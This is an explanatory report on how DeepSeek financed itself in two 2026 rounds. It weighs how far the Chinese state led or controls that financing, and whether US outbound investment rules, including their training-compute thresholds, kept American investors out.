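# Chinese state financing of DeepSeek and the US–China AI race

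## DeepSeek and its two funding rounds of 2026

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence lab in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who made his fortune with a hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. The lab builds large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. These models learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. For three years, Liang's money was the lab's only funding. In 2026 it raised more than 150 billion yuan (over $22 billion) in two rounds. Some of the money came from Liang, but most came from outside investors, including funds and companies owned by the Chinese state.

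A language model is a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is the far shorter computation that the finished model performs each time someone sends it a question. Both need processing capacity, called compute, which is measured in chips or arithmetic operations. The American company Nvidia is the leading supplier of the chips, and US export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A Chinese lab can therefore have plenty of money and still be short of compute.

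OpenAI and Anthropic, the American labs with which the press usually compares DeepSeek, sell proprietary models. They keep the weights secret, so customers can use the models only through the owner's service. DeepSeek's models are open-weight (newspapers mostly write "open-source"), so anyone with enough hardware may download the weights and run them. As the newsletter ChinaTalk explained in *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a company that runs a DeepSeek model on its own machines owes the lab nothing, so the lab's business income has to come from customers who pay to use the models on DeepSeek's servers.

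### Three years on a hedge fund's money

Liang grew up in Zhanjiang, on the southern coast, and studied electronics and communication engineering at Zhejiang University. According to Fortune (2025), he began writing algorithms for stock trading soon after his master's degree in 2010 and opened his first investment firm in 2013. His later firm, High-Flyer, is a quantitative fund, meaning that software picks its trades. It collected processors early. In a 2023 interview that the Chinese business writer 姚 (2026) quotes in *这份42页的PDF，确实很"梁文锋"*, Liang said the number of cards grew from one at the start to 100 by 2015, 1,000 by 2019, and then 10,000. He said that many people would suspect a hidden business logic behind the purchases, but that the motive was mainly curiosity. He also said that anyone looking for a commercial reason to do basic research might not find one.

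*Deepseek*, ChinaTalk's translation of a 2024 interview with Liang, describes DeepSeek as the only one of seven major Chinese start-ups building large models that had no consumer applications and no developed plan for making money. It had not raised capital either. The Information, an American technology news site, later reported that DeepSeek had turned down several investment offers from China's top venture capital firms and technology companies.

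On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. The lab published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use, and charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) to use the model on its own servers. A week later its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. DeepSeek also claimed that it had trained R1 on a fraction of the compute behind comparable American models. Investors had been counting on enormous chip purchases that might not be needed if this was true, and US technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Fortune noted at the time that some people doubted the lab's cost figures for V3, the model that preceded R1.

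R1 turned a research group into a national symbol. Officials invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, where he sat among grey-haired academics and heads of state conglomerates, according to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, carried by Fidelity. Feng (2025) reported for the South China Morning Post that by April hundreds of people a day were visiting the Guangdong village where Liang grew up, and villagers had set up souvenir stalls. Much of what commentators later read into the financing rests on this reputation, and a state fund's investment in an obscure lab would have drawn far less comment.

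### Why Liang changed course

The first reported reason for taking outside money was to retain staff. AI researchers typically receive most of their pay as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed now. If a company has never sold shares to outsiders, nobody can say what its options are worth, so competitors can easily lure its researchers away with large, definite pay packages. A sale to outside investors solves this by setting a share price. Some of DeepSeek's researchers had already left for ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Russian business site Инк. The Financial Times reported in *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks* that Liang at first wanted to raise only a nominal sum to set a price. The early figures fit that account. The Information reported in mid-April 2026 that DeepSeek was seeking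 outside capital at a valuation above $10 billion, and 陳, in *DeepSeek註冊資本大增50%！梁文鋒持股從1%變34%*, put the sum at no less than $300 million, or about 3% of the company.

Options do not explain why the round ended up about 25 times larger. In May, the Financial Times reported that the valuation under discussion had more than doubled from $20 billion within weeks, and suggested that at that price Liang might as well raise a large reserve for compute. In late June, three people familiar with Liang's thinking told The Information that he had changed his mind because of Mythos, a model that the American lab Anthropic had previewed in April and that could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Next Web's summary, *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026), Liang concluded that matching Mythos would take far more money for data and compute.

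The two explanations are compatible. Talks with investors were under way by the middle of the month in which Anthropic showed Mythos, so the model may have prompted the round or only enlarged it. Both explanations are hearsay about one man's reasons, but the accounts agree that the first purpose was to keep researchers and that buying compute later became the larger one.

### The first round

On 6 May the Financial Times, citing four people with knowledge of the discussions, reported that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, the state's main chip investor, known as the Big Fund, was in talks to lead the round at a valuation of about $45 billion. A lead investor negotiates the price and terms on which the others join, and usually invests the most. The same day, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek could be valued at up to $50 billion in first fundraising* (2026) that DeepSeek could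 raise $3–4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion. It identified a different possible lead investor, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a 60-billion-yuan fund that the state set up in January 2025. The Big Fund is the main backer of this fund, so the two reports may describe the same talks.

About two days after the round was first described as state-led, The Information reported on 8 May that Liang planned to be the largest investor and that the target had grown to as much as 50 billion yuan. By the middle of June the round had closed at slightly more than that, about $7.4 billion, the largest first fundraising by any Chinese start-up. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Liang put in around $3 billion and the National AI Fund around $150 million, after the fund scaled down plans that had at one point included leading the round. Tencent,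 which runs the messaging service WeChat, and the battery maker CATL were the best-known outside backers. Most of the outside investors bought in through a partnership that Liang manages.

DeepSeek, a private company with no routine duty to disclose, announced none of this. The first public evidence came from a luggage manufacturer, Anhui Korrun, which told the stock exchange on 16 July that a fund in which it held a small share had spent 2.9 billion yuan on an indirect 0.8265% stake in DeepSeek. That implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, or $51.8 billion, as Reuters reported in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). A second company, Jiuan Medical, disclosed an investment of 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies roughly 357 billion yuan and agrees with the first figure after allowing for rounding. Neither company stated whether its fund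 had bought new or existing shares, or with what rights, so applying this valuation to the whole round is an inference, though it is in line with what the unnamed sources had said.

### The leak and the pause

By mid-July, within weeks of its first round, DeepSeek was talking to investors about raising at least 10 billion yuan more at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times ran as *DeepSeek preparing for IPO filing as soon as end-2026*. A pre-money valuation is the value the parties put on a company before the new cash arrives, and a post-money valuation adds that cash. Comparing the first round's post-money valuation of 351 billion yuan with the second's pre-money valuation of 480 billion gives a rise in share price of more than a third in about a month.

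Around 21 July, a 42-page PDF began to spread on the Chinese internet. It purported to be the transcript of an online meeting on 20 May at which Liang spoke to the first-round investors and took their questions. According to a note in the document, which 姚 reproduces, speech-recognition software transcribed an audio file of about three hours and 44 minutes, and an AI system then tidied the text. The text does not distinguish between speakers, and the note warns that some names and figures may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording. 姚 searched for that recording inside and outside China and found no trace of it, nor any public confirmation by Liang or the company.

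The best evidence that the minutes are real comes from the newspaper National Business Daily. Its reporters 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, obtained a copy and took it to an institutional investor in DeepSeek. The investor confirmed that the meeting took place in May and said the contents were genuine. DeepSeek did not answer the reporters' questions. Fan and Li (2026), in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, wrote that they had not verified the text and that DeepSeek did not immediately reply to them.

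One unnamed investor vouched for the 34,000-character transcript, which is decent support for the general drift of the conversation but weak support for any single number in it. The English translation by The Low Down, the newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, contains an apparent example of a serious transcription error. An investor asks about a coding agent "catching up to the MILES/office level", and the translators explain in a note that Miles is DeepSeek's in-house training software. The investor more likely said "Mythos" and "Opus", two Anthropic models. That would explain why Liang calls the "office" target fairly certain and the other one only a goal. The same software transcribed the figures, so they may also contain errors.

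The minutes match press reports on why DeepSeek raised money. The speaker calls a stable team perhaps the company's only core interest and says the financing made it safer because employees received more options. The passages that the state-owned outlet Yicai published, and that Reuters relayed in *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, describe computing power as the biggest constraint. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at nearly any mental task. Liang had already described this goal in earlier interviews. The posts went viral because of their candour about depending on Nvidia's chips and trailing the United States.

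It also interrupted the fundraising. On 25 July Fan and Li reported that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors orally that they would not be signing agreements in the coming days as expected. Their sources said that the suspension stemmed partly from Liang's frustration at the online reports and that talks might resume later. ChinaTalk reported that Liang had also postponed plans for a stock-market listing. Bloomberg reported in August that the round had resumed.

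### The second round and the planned listing

Rising sales helped. The Information reported in late August that DeepSeek took in about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) in the first seven months of 2026, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. In September Liang told investors that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion, according to a later Wall Street Journal report in Mint. An annualised figure scales sales from a recent short period up to a full year, so it is much higher than the revenue already earned when sales are growing this fast.

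The round closed in October. According to *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, a Bloomberg report published by The Straits Times, DeepSeek raised its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion as investors asked to join, and finished with about 100 billion. Tencent and CATL were again among the largest backers, followed closely this time by the state-owned telephone company China Mobile and an arm of the state-owned investment bank Citic Securities. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had each raised more than $100 billion.

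DeepSeek again published nothing about the round, but a public record again supplied some of the details. On 17 November the company registry added a new shareholder, a partnership through which 31 outside investors hold their interest. Yicai Global, in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), put the partnership's stake at 17.3% and the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). The registry does not show how much the investors paid. Press reports put the sum at 105.5 billion yuan. 經濟通, in *DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026), gave that sum but a different valuation, 607.8 billion yuan.

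DeepSeek's valuation can be roughly checked against its registered capital, the nominal amount in which a Chinese company records its owners' shares. The technology site IT之家 reported in *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* that this rose by 21.1%, from 16.4 million yuan to 19.9 million. If all the money raised bought new shares at one price, it equalled 21.1% of the company's value before the round. That value would be 105.5 ÷ 0.211, or 500 billion yuan, the valuation Reuters reported in July when the talks began. Adding the new money would bring it to 605.5 billion, closer to the lower of the two published figures. Articles about the same round quote both $74 billion and $92 billion because the first is the valuation before the new money and the second is the valuation after it.

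DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). In September it recruited Yan Wentao, a former venture capitalist, as chief financial officer. On 24 November the company changed its registration again, adding telecommunications services and the import and export of goods and technology, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务*. People close to the plans told the Wall Street Journal in October that DeepSeek aimed to list early in 2027. It cannot apply until its accounts are ready, which its accountants were due to finish by the end of December, and applying would require it to publish a prospectus with audited figures.

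## Whether the state led the financing

Strictly speaking, a state-led round is one in which a state body is the lead investor. Newspapers use the phrase more loosely. When they call DeepSeek's financing state-led, they may mean that the state dictated the terms, supplied most of the money, or holds votes in the company, or that officials can get what they want from Liang whoever owns the shares. Any of these can be true without the others. The evidence for each also varies. Stock-exchange filings and the company registry contain evidence of the amounts invested and the stakes held, but only unnamed people have described the votes, and informal influence may leave no evidence.

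### A plan reported as a fact

DeepSeek had not yet received any money when Fortune reported, on 19 May 2026, that it had just taken its first outside investment. The article said the "check came from the Chinese government" and named the Big Fund as the lead investor, but the reports it relied on had described talks. Liang met the investors online on 20 May, and the round closed in mid-June. Eleven days before the article, The Information had reported that Liang planned to be the largest investor himself.

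Fortune had better support for its broader claim that state money increasingly powers Chinese AI. It cited a count by the data firm PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025. But the count includes every deal with a state investor, however small the investment, so it cannot show how often the state led the financing.

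The fund's expected role in the DeepSeek round shrank within weeks. By 8 May it was expected to be only the second-largest investor, behind Liang, whose share was about 40%, according to CoinEx's *William Liang personally invests $20 billion to lead the first round* (2026). The article, a summary of The Information's report, gets Liang's share right but overstates the size of the round tenfold. By the close, at least seven investors, including Liang, had each invested at least about three times as much as the fund. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, noted on 18 June that the outcome contradicted the earlier speculation about the Big Fund.

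The Wall Street Journal's sources said the fund had scaled down its plans, but the report, as carried by Mint, gives no reason. Price is the simplest explanation. The National AI Fund is a limited partnership in Shanghai with a registered capital of 60.06 billion yuan, according to the investment database Fundable. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* describes its parents as a Shanghai investment manager and the third phase of the Big Fund. In April, when DeepSeek wanted about $300 million, the fund could have supplied all of it with 3 or 4% of its capital. Matching Liang's 20 billion yuan would have put a third of its capital into a single company, when its job is to invest across the whole industry. But a lead investor does not have to invest the most, so price alone does not explain why the fund also gave up the negotiating role.

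Liang may not have wanted the state fund to lead the first round. In early 2025 he was wary of investors with links to the state because he thought ties to Beijing would make it harder to spread DeepSeek's models abroad, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the news agency Interfax-Ukraine. But that was more than a year before the round, and by then he had dropped his general objection to outside money. He later accepted far more state money in the second round. He protected his control of the company in both rounds. Most likely, his decision to put in 20 billion yuan himself removed the need for a lead investor, and the rising price made it difficult for the fund to insist on the role. No one involved has confirmed this.

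### Who set the terms

Before outside money arrived, Liang raised his direct stake in DeepSeek from 1% to 34%, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*. He did this in April by taking up all the new shares when the company's registered capital rose from 10 million to 15 million yuan. A partnership he controlled held the other 66%. Together, these holdings gave him 84.29% of the company's profits and control of all the votes.

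The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported Liang's direct holding under the headline *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake*. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes to amend a company's articles or change its capital, so anyone with more than a third can block either. Liang did not need a veto while he controlled everything else, but it would protect him if he lost control of the partnership.

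Most outside investors then put their money into a second kind of vehicle, a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners supply money and share in the profits. Liang manages the partnership, which owns the shares in DeepSeek. Tencent's 10 billion yuan therefore bought a claim on part of what those shares earn, but it did not make Tencent a shareholder of DeepSeek, and Liang decides how the shares vote.

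The Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網 relayed The Information's report of the other conditions in *傳DeepSeek完成逾2200億融資 特殊交易結構引熱議*. Investors may not sell for five years and should not expect board seats. Liang's team also demanded to know which people and institutions were behind each investing fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown parties. In return, investors receive financial information early and may invest ahead of others in later rounds. The lock-up ends early if DeepSeek goes public within the five years, the Chinese technology site Zhidx reported in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

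The National AI Fund was exempt from these terms. It bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, has voting rights, and may sell at any time, according to The Paypers. The Information reported this account on 15 June, citing two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Reuters could not verify it at the time, according to The Standard's *Chinas DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*. Registry entries from November show the same kind of partnership in the second round, which makes the account of the first more credible, but the published entries do not show who may vote or sell.

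A lead investor normally negotiates protections that the other investors share. The fund obtained an exception only for itself, and the other investors were left with Liang's terms. This suggests that the state fund had enough standing to refuse the partnership, but it is poor evidence that the state designed the round.

In the second round, state-owned investors mostly had to accept the partnership too. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, citing the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that investors needed DeepSeek's approval to take part, received little information and had almost no room to negotiate. Some state investors reportedly stayed out because they would not enter the structure. Their refusal suggests that the state was not setting the terms.

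The interruption in July fits the same pattern. According to 香港01's *不滿投資者交流內容被洩叫停融資 DeepSeek據報極速重啟籌500億*, some would-be investors had still heard nothing after the talks restarted. In August, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* reported that the valuation before new money was still about 500 billion yuan, so investors got no discount for waiting.

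### Who supplied the money

The table gives the reported contributions in billions of yuan. The first-round figures come mainly from TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026), and the second-round figures from 聯合新聞網's summary of The Information, *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*. The more exact figure of 0.98 billion for the fund's first investment comes from 郑 (2026), *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*.

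| Investor | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none reported |
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and its chairman | 5 | 10 |
| Monolith (venture capital) | 3 | 7.5 |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | 3.5 |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | none reported |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | sum not reported |
| China Mobile (state-owned) | – | 8 |
| Citic Securities (state-owned) | – | 8 |
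| National AI Fund (state) | 0.98 | about 1 |
| Whole round | about 51 | about 105.5 |

The state fund provided only 1.9% of the money in the first round (0.98 billion of 51 billion yuan), compared with 39% from Liang and almost 20% from Tencent. Its share of the company was smaller still and depends on the valuation. One of Jiang's sources valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan after the round, which would give the fund 0.25%. The 351 billion yuan that Reuters derived from Anhui Korrun's filing would give it 0.28%.

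Korrun's figure deserves more weight than an unnamed source's because a listed company is accountable to the exchange for its filings. Korrun's account is also consistent with press reports of Monolith's contribution. The vehicle in which Korrun invested belongs to Monolith, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, and the vehicle's 2.9 billion yuan is close to the 3 billion that Monolith reportedly contributed. The difference in valuation hardly matters for the fund, which holds roughly a quarter of one percent either way.

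The second round provides much stronger evidence of state backing. At the end of October, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* published details of the round that its reporters had obtained, and Chinese and Taiwanese outlets repeated its figure that state-owned investors had supplied 27% of the money. That is 28.5 billion yuan out of 105.5 billion, about 29 times what the state put into the first round. China Mobile and Citic Securities together supplied 16 billion, and the National AI Fund about 1 billion. Other state-owned investors included China Telecom, the investment bank CICC and the insurer China Life, which each put in between 2 and 8 billion.

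The Information's totals are consistent. It reports that the state provided 18.8% of the money raised across the two rounds and Liang 12.8%. The rounds raised 156.5 billion yuan in total, so the state's share is 29.4 billion, which matches 28.5 billion plus the fund's first investment. Liang's share is 20 billion, all of which he had already invested in June, so he seems to have added nothing in the second round.

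The significance of the 27% figure depends on which investors count as the state. Guancha reported that the state's share was more than a fifth, which is consistent with 27% but less precise. The chipmaker SMIC, which has large state shareholders, also invested an undisclosed sum, and it is unclear whether the 27% includes it. The figure would also exclude any state money inside the venture capital funds, whose backers Liang's team checked but did not publish. On any of these counts, private investors supplied most of the money.

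Counted as one investor, though, the state was the largest in the second round, with nearly three times Tencent's contribution. The main disagreement is over whether to count a telephone company, a broker and an insurer together. They have separate managements and their own reasons to invest. China Mobile and China Telecom run data centres, for example, and Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing. But they have the same ultimate owner, and the Communist Party appoints their top managers. Evidence that someone in Beijing told them to invest, or divided the sum among them, would justify treating them as a single investor, but no report of the round has described such an instruction.

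### What the registry adds

Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds the new investors' shares, has a registered capital of 3.44 billion yuan. 經濟通 reported that this capital was 6,000 yuan before the investors joined. Like DeepSeek's own registered capital, the 3.44 billion yuan is nominal and does not show what anyone paid, but each partner's share of it can be used to check the figures reported in the press.

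The leaked investments are in proportion to the partnership stakes listed by IT之家. Tencent holds 9.5653% of Chengyan, so if it paid 10 billion yuan, the whole partnership received about 104.5 billion. China Mobile's 7.6522% for 8 billion and Monolith's 7.174% for 7.5 billion give the same total. Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, so that total would value the company at about 605.5 billion yuan after the round.

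The rise in registered capital implies the same value, which is below both published figures, 615.5 and 607.8 billion. DeepSeek has confirmed neither figure. 世界新聞網's *中國AI行業最大單輪融資 促DeepSeek梁文鋒身價飆550億美元* notes this about the lower one. The calculation assumes that everyone paid the same price per share, which is reasonable because three investors' numbers agree so closely.

The registry also appears to reflect a second purchase by the National AI Fund. The new shares that DeepSeek issued amount to 17.427% of the company, and Chengyan holds 17.265%, so someone else must have bought the remaining 0.162%. At a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan, that stake cost 0.98 billion, exactly what the fund paid in June. The Information reported that the fund had invested the same amount again, but the lists of Chengyan's partners in IT之家 and Yicai Global do not include it. The fund very probably bought shares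 directly again, outside Liang's partnership, although nobody has reported this. Its two purchases together would now come to about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

The state's holdings from both rounds total a little under 5% of the company. IT之家 estimates Liang's direct and indirect interest at 67.42%.

### What a 0.4% vote can do

郑 reports that investors in the second round have no votes, like most of those in the first. Liang's own firm needs almost no ownership to control Chengyan. Its share fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when the 31 outside partners joined, but it is still the managing partner, and Liang owns 99% of the firm. China Mobile indirectly holds about 1.3% of DeepSeek, more than three times the fund's interest, but has no say in how the underlying shares are voted.

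The state's voting power therefore comes only from the National AI Fund's shares, and Liang can pass any resolution without them, including one that needs a two-thirds majority. The fund also holds far less than the tenth of the votes that Chinese company law requires to call a special meeting. The law does let even the smallest direct shareholder in a limited company attend meetings, read the minutes and ask to inspect the accounts. Partners in Chengyan, including Tencent, get whatever information their contracts promise them, so the fund may well have more information about DeepSeek than Tencent does.

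Contracts can give a small shareholder much more power than its votes do. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Critics call such holdings golden shares. If the National AI Fund has a director at DeepSeek or must approve certain decisions, it has more power than its vote suggests.

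CIW argues that Beijing holds the only outside vote, that no private investor can counterbalance it, and that the state therefore directly governs DeepSeek, including its plans for future models, licensing and deals abroad. Its facts about the votes match other reports, but its conclusion goes well beyond them, because a vote of less than half a percent does not give the state control over a company's plans. CIW also mentions an outside "seat", but names no director and describes no power of approval.

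虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) gives a much narrower version, in which the state may vote only on matters involving computing power. It cites no source for this and warns that nobody had officially confirmed the deal's terms. If it were true, the fund would generally have weaker voting rights than an ordinary shareholder, but possibly special rights on computing power.

No public document settles the matter. DeepSeek filed new articles of association on 24 November, according to IT之家, and those articles or a private shareholders' agreement could contain special rights. The prospectus for the planned listing should disclose any such rights if they exist. The fund's documented rights so far are a small ordinary vote, on better terms than other investors received.

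### Two companies with larger state stakes

The state clearly led the financing of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In 2020 the second phase of the Big Fund and a fund belonging to the city of Shanghai put $2.25 billion into the subsidiary that runs SMIC's most advanced production lines. SMIC's share of the subsidiary fell to about 38.5%, and state funds held the rest. The Big Fund also owned shares in the parent company, and executives of the firm that manages the fund sat on SMIC's board. As far as anyone has reported, the state has neither supplied most of the capital for a particular DeepSeek facility nor had representatives on its board.

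SMIC is still a hard case, because the company states that no shareholder controls it. Several state bodies own large stakes, but none has a majority. Anyone who calls SMIC state-led is adding up separate state investors, and would need a reason not to do the same for the 28.5 billion yuan in DeepSeek's second round. The better reason is that SMIC's state shareholders have voting rights, while China Mobile and Citic Securities reportedly have none in DeepSeek.

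Voting rights can understate a government's influence over a company, as the US stake in Intel shows. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10% of the American chipmaker for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. The deal made it one of Intel's largest shareholders, with a percentage stake about 25 times the National AI Fund's in DeepSeek. But it took no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most questions, which made the stake nearly passive in voting terms. Two weeks before the deal, when the government owned no shares, President Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The executive kept the job after visiting the White House, and the agreement on the stake followed. Beijing's voting rights in DeepSeek may also understate its influence.

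### Influence without shares

The strongest evidence of Beijing's power over AI companies comes from regulation, not ownership. Fortune reported that in late April 2026, China's top economic planning body told Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without government clearance. It needed no shareholder vote to do this, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek could ignore a similar instruction.

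The state also controls things that DeepSeek needs. It owns the largest banks, and one of them, Bank of China, offered Liang a low-interest loan in early 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The planned listing gives officials more immediate leverage, because a company can sell shares on the STAR Market only after the Shanghai exchange reviews its application and the national securities regulator registers it. Liang's partnership keeps investors from outvoting him but doesn't protect him from regulators. Since a listing ends the five-year lock-up early, the exchange and the regulator will also help decide when Tencent, CATL and the other investors can get their money out.

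This is a good argument that Beijing can influence DeepSeek, but a weak one that it led the financing, because the state has the same powers over every large technology company in China and had them over DeepSeek when Liang's hedge fund was paying for everything. Evidence that the money changed something would be a decision that DeepSeek made differently after June because of its new shareholders. No such decision has come to light, though half a year is a short time and such decisions rarely become public. Foreign governments may react to the state fund's name on the shareholder register however much voting power it has.

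Liang was reportedly blunter at the meeting on 20 May, when someone suggested DeepSeek might learn from Bell Labs, the research arm of the former American telephone monopoly. In the leaked minutes, as translated by The Low Down, he answers that Bell Labs did not have to make money and DeepSeek does, because "the government won't give me a single cent". Within a month the National AI Fund had invested 98 billion cents in DeepSeek. Liang almost certainly knew of the fund's interest when he spoke, so if the transcript is accurate, he was probably referring to grants, meaning that the state might buy shares in DeepSeek but he did not expect it to keep the lab alive if the business failed.

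## Why American investors held back

The press has not named any American firm among the backers in either of DeepSeek's funding rounds. The earliest explanation came before either round, in The Information's report of 17 April 2026 on DeepSeek's search for capital. According to the Reuters reporters Sultan and Kachwala, The Information wrote that some US venture capitalists "might hesitate" because the start-up is Chinese. Quartz paraphrased the same passage, writing that DeepSeek's origins could give American backers pause.

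This was a judgement about how investors would probably behave, and neither summary names a fund that DeepSeek approached or one that turned it down. Sultan and Kachwala do mention a Reuters report from earlier in the year that DeepSeek had trained one of its newest models on Nvidia's most advanced chip, despite the US ban on selling it to China. That might worry a careful fund whatever the law on investment.

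Hesitation also implies a choice. By the time the first round closed in June, US law probably left American funds without one.

### What the US rule covers

The outbound investment rule, which began with an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023, took effect on 2 January 2025. It bans some investments, requires investors to report others to the US Treasury, and leaves the rest unrestricted. Fortune described it too broadly as a ban on backing Chinese AI and chip companies.

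The *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, binds every "US person", meaning American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches), and anyone physically in the United States. An American parent company must also report its foreign subsidiaries' deals and take reasonable steps to prevent any it could not lawfully make itself. Besides ordinary share purchases, the rule covers convertible notes, joint ventures, and loans that give the lender a share of profits or a say in choosing directors.

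For an AI company, the outcome depends on what its systems are for and how much computation went into training them.

| What the Chinese company develops | Effect on a US investor |
|---|---|
| AI trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Ban |
| AI trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Ban |
| AI intended, or designed exclusively, for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban |
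| AI trained with more than 10²³ operations | Notice |
| AI designed so that it can serve military, intelligence or surveillance purposes among others | Notice |
| AI intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Notice |

Investors must give notice within 30 days of closing a deal. A deal that would otherwise require only notice is illegal if the Chinese company is on any of several US government blacklists.

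The Treasury explained in the Federal Register (2024) that it chose a threshold of 10²³ operations by looking at how many publicly known Chinese models each option would cover. It expected to revise the numbers as the technology changed. One commenter had wanted the restrictions to start at 10²⁶ operations, which would have left DeepSeek's current models well outside them.

### Where DeepSeek's flagship falls

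V4-Pro, the larger of the two models in DeepSeek's V4 series, is close enough to the ban threshold that the counting method matters. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pre-trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, according to the lab's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

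The usual estimate allows six operations per active parameter per token, about two for processing the token and four for working out how to adjust the parameter. That gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 97 times the threshold for notice and 3% below the threshold for a ban. The smaller V4-Flash, which has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the threshold for a ban.

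But Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* describes the standard count of training compute as pre-training plus post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. The rule's definitions refer simply to the computing power used in training. If post-training counts, V4-Pro crosses the threshold once that stage uses a little over 3% as much computation as pre-training.

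V4-Pro very likely used more computation. DeepSeek's report describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, and then training one model to imitate them all. *DeepSeek V4*, an unsigned online summary, says post-training for the earlier V3.2 used over 10% as much computation as pre-training. The summary is a weak source and has no figure for V4, but adding 10% would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations. The six-operations formula also leaves out part of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with text length, so the starting figure is probably a little low.

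It would still have been risky for an American fund to invest on the grounds that nobody could prove V4-Pro exceeded the rule's threshold. Under the rule, investors are expected to make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and a company's refusal to answer questions counts as a warning sign. Knowledge also includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen in future. DeepSeek was raising money largely to buy compute, so an investor could hardly claim to expect that its next flagship would need less than the last.

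### Penalties and openings

American investors who broke the outbound investment rules, even by mistake, risked a civil penalty of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever was greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). On a $100 million stake, the fine could reach $200 million. A wilful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell, which would have been difficult under Liang's five-year lock-up.

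Investing through Liang's partnership would not have avoided the problem. The rule applies to Americans who become limited partners in a foreign fund that they know is likely to invest in Chinese AI, if the fund then makes a covered deal. It exempts commitments of up to $2 million and investors whose contract keeps their money out of such deals. Neither exemption would have been much use to a venture capital firm that wanted a substantial stake in DeepSeek.

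The Treasury has enforced the rule even for tiny investments. It fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 because a Chinese fund under its control invested $92,478 in a Shanghai robotics company without reporting it. The investment itself appears to have been legal, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, so the fine cannot explain any caution during DeepSeek's first round.

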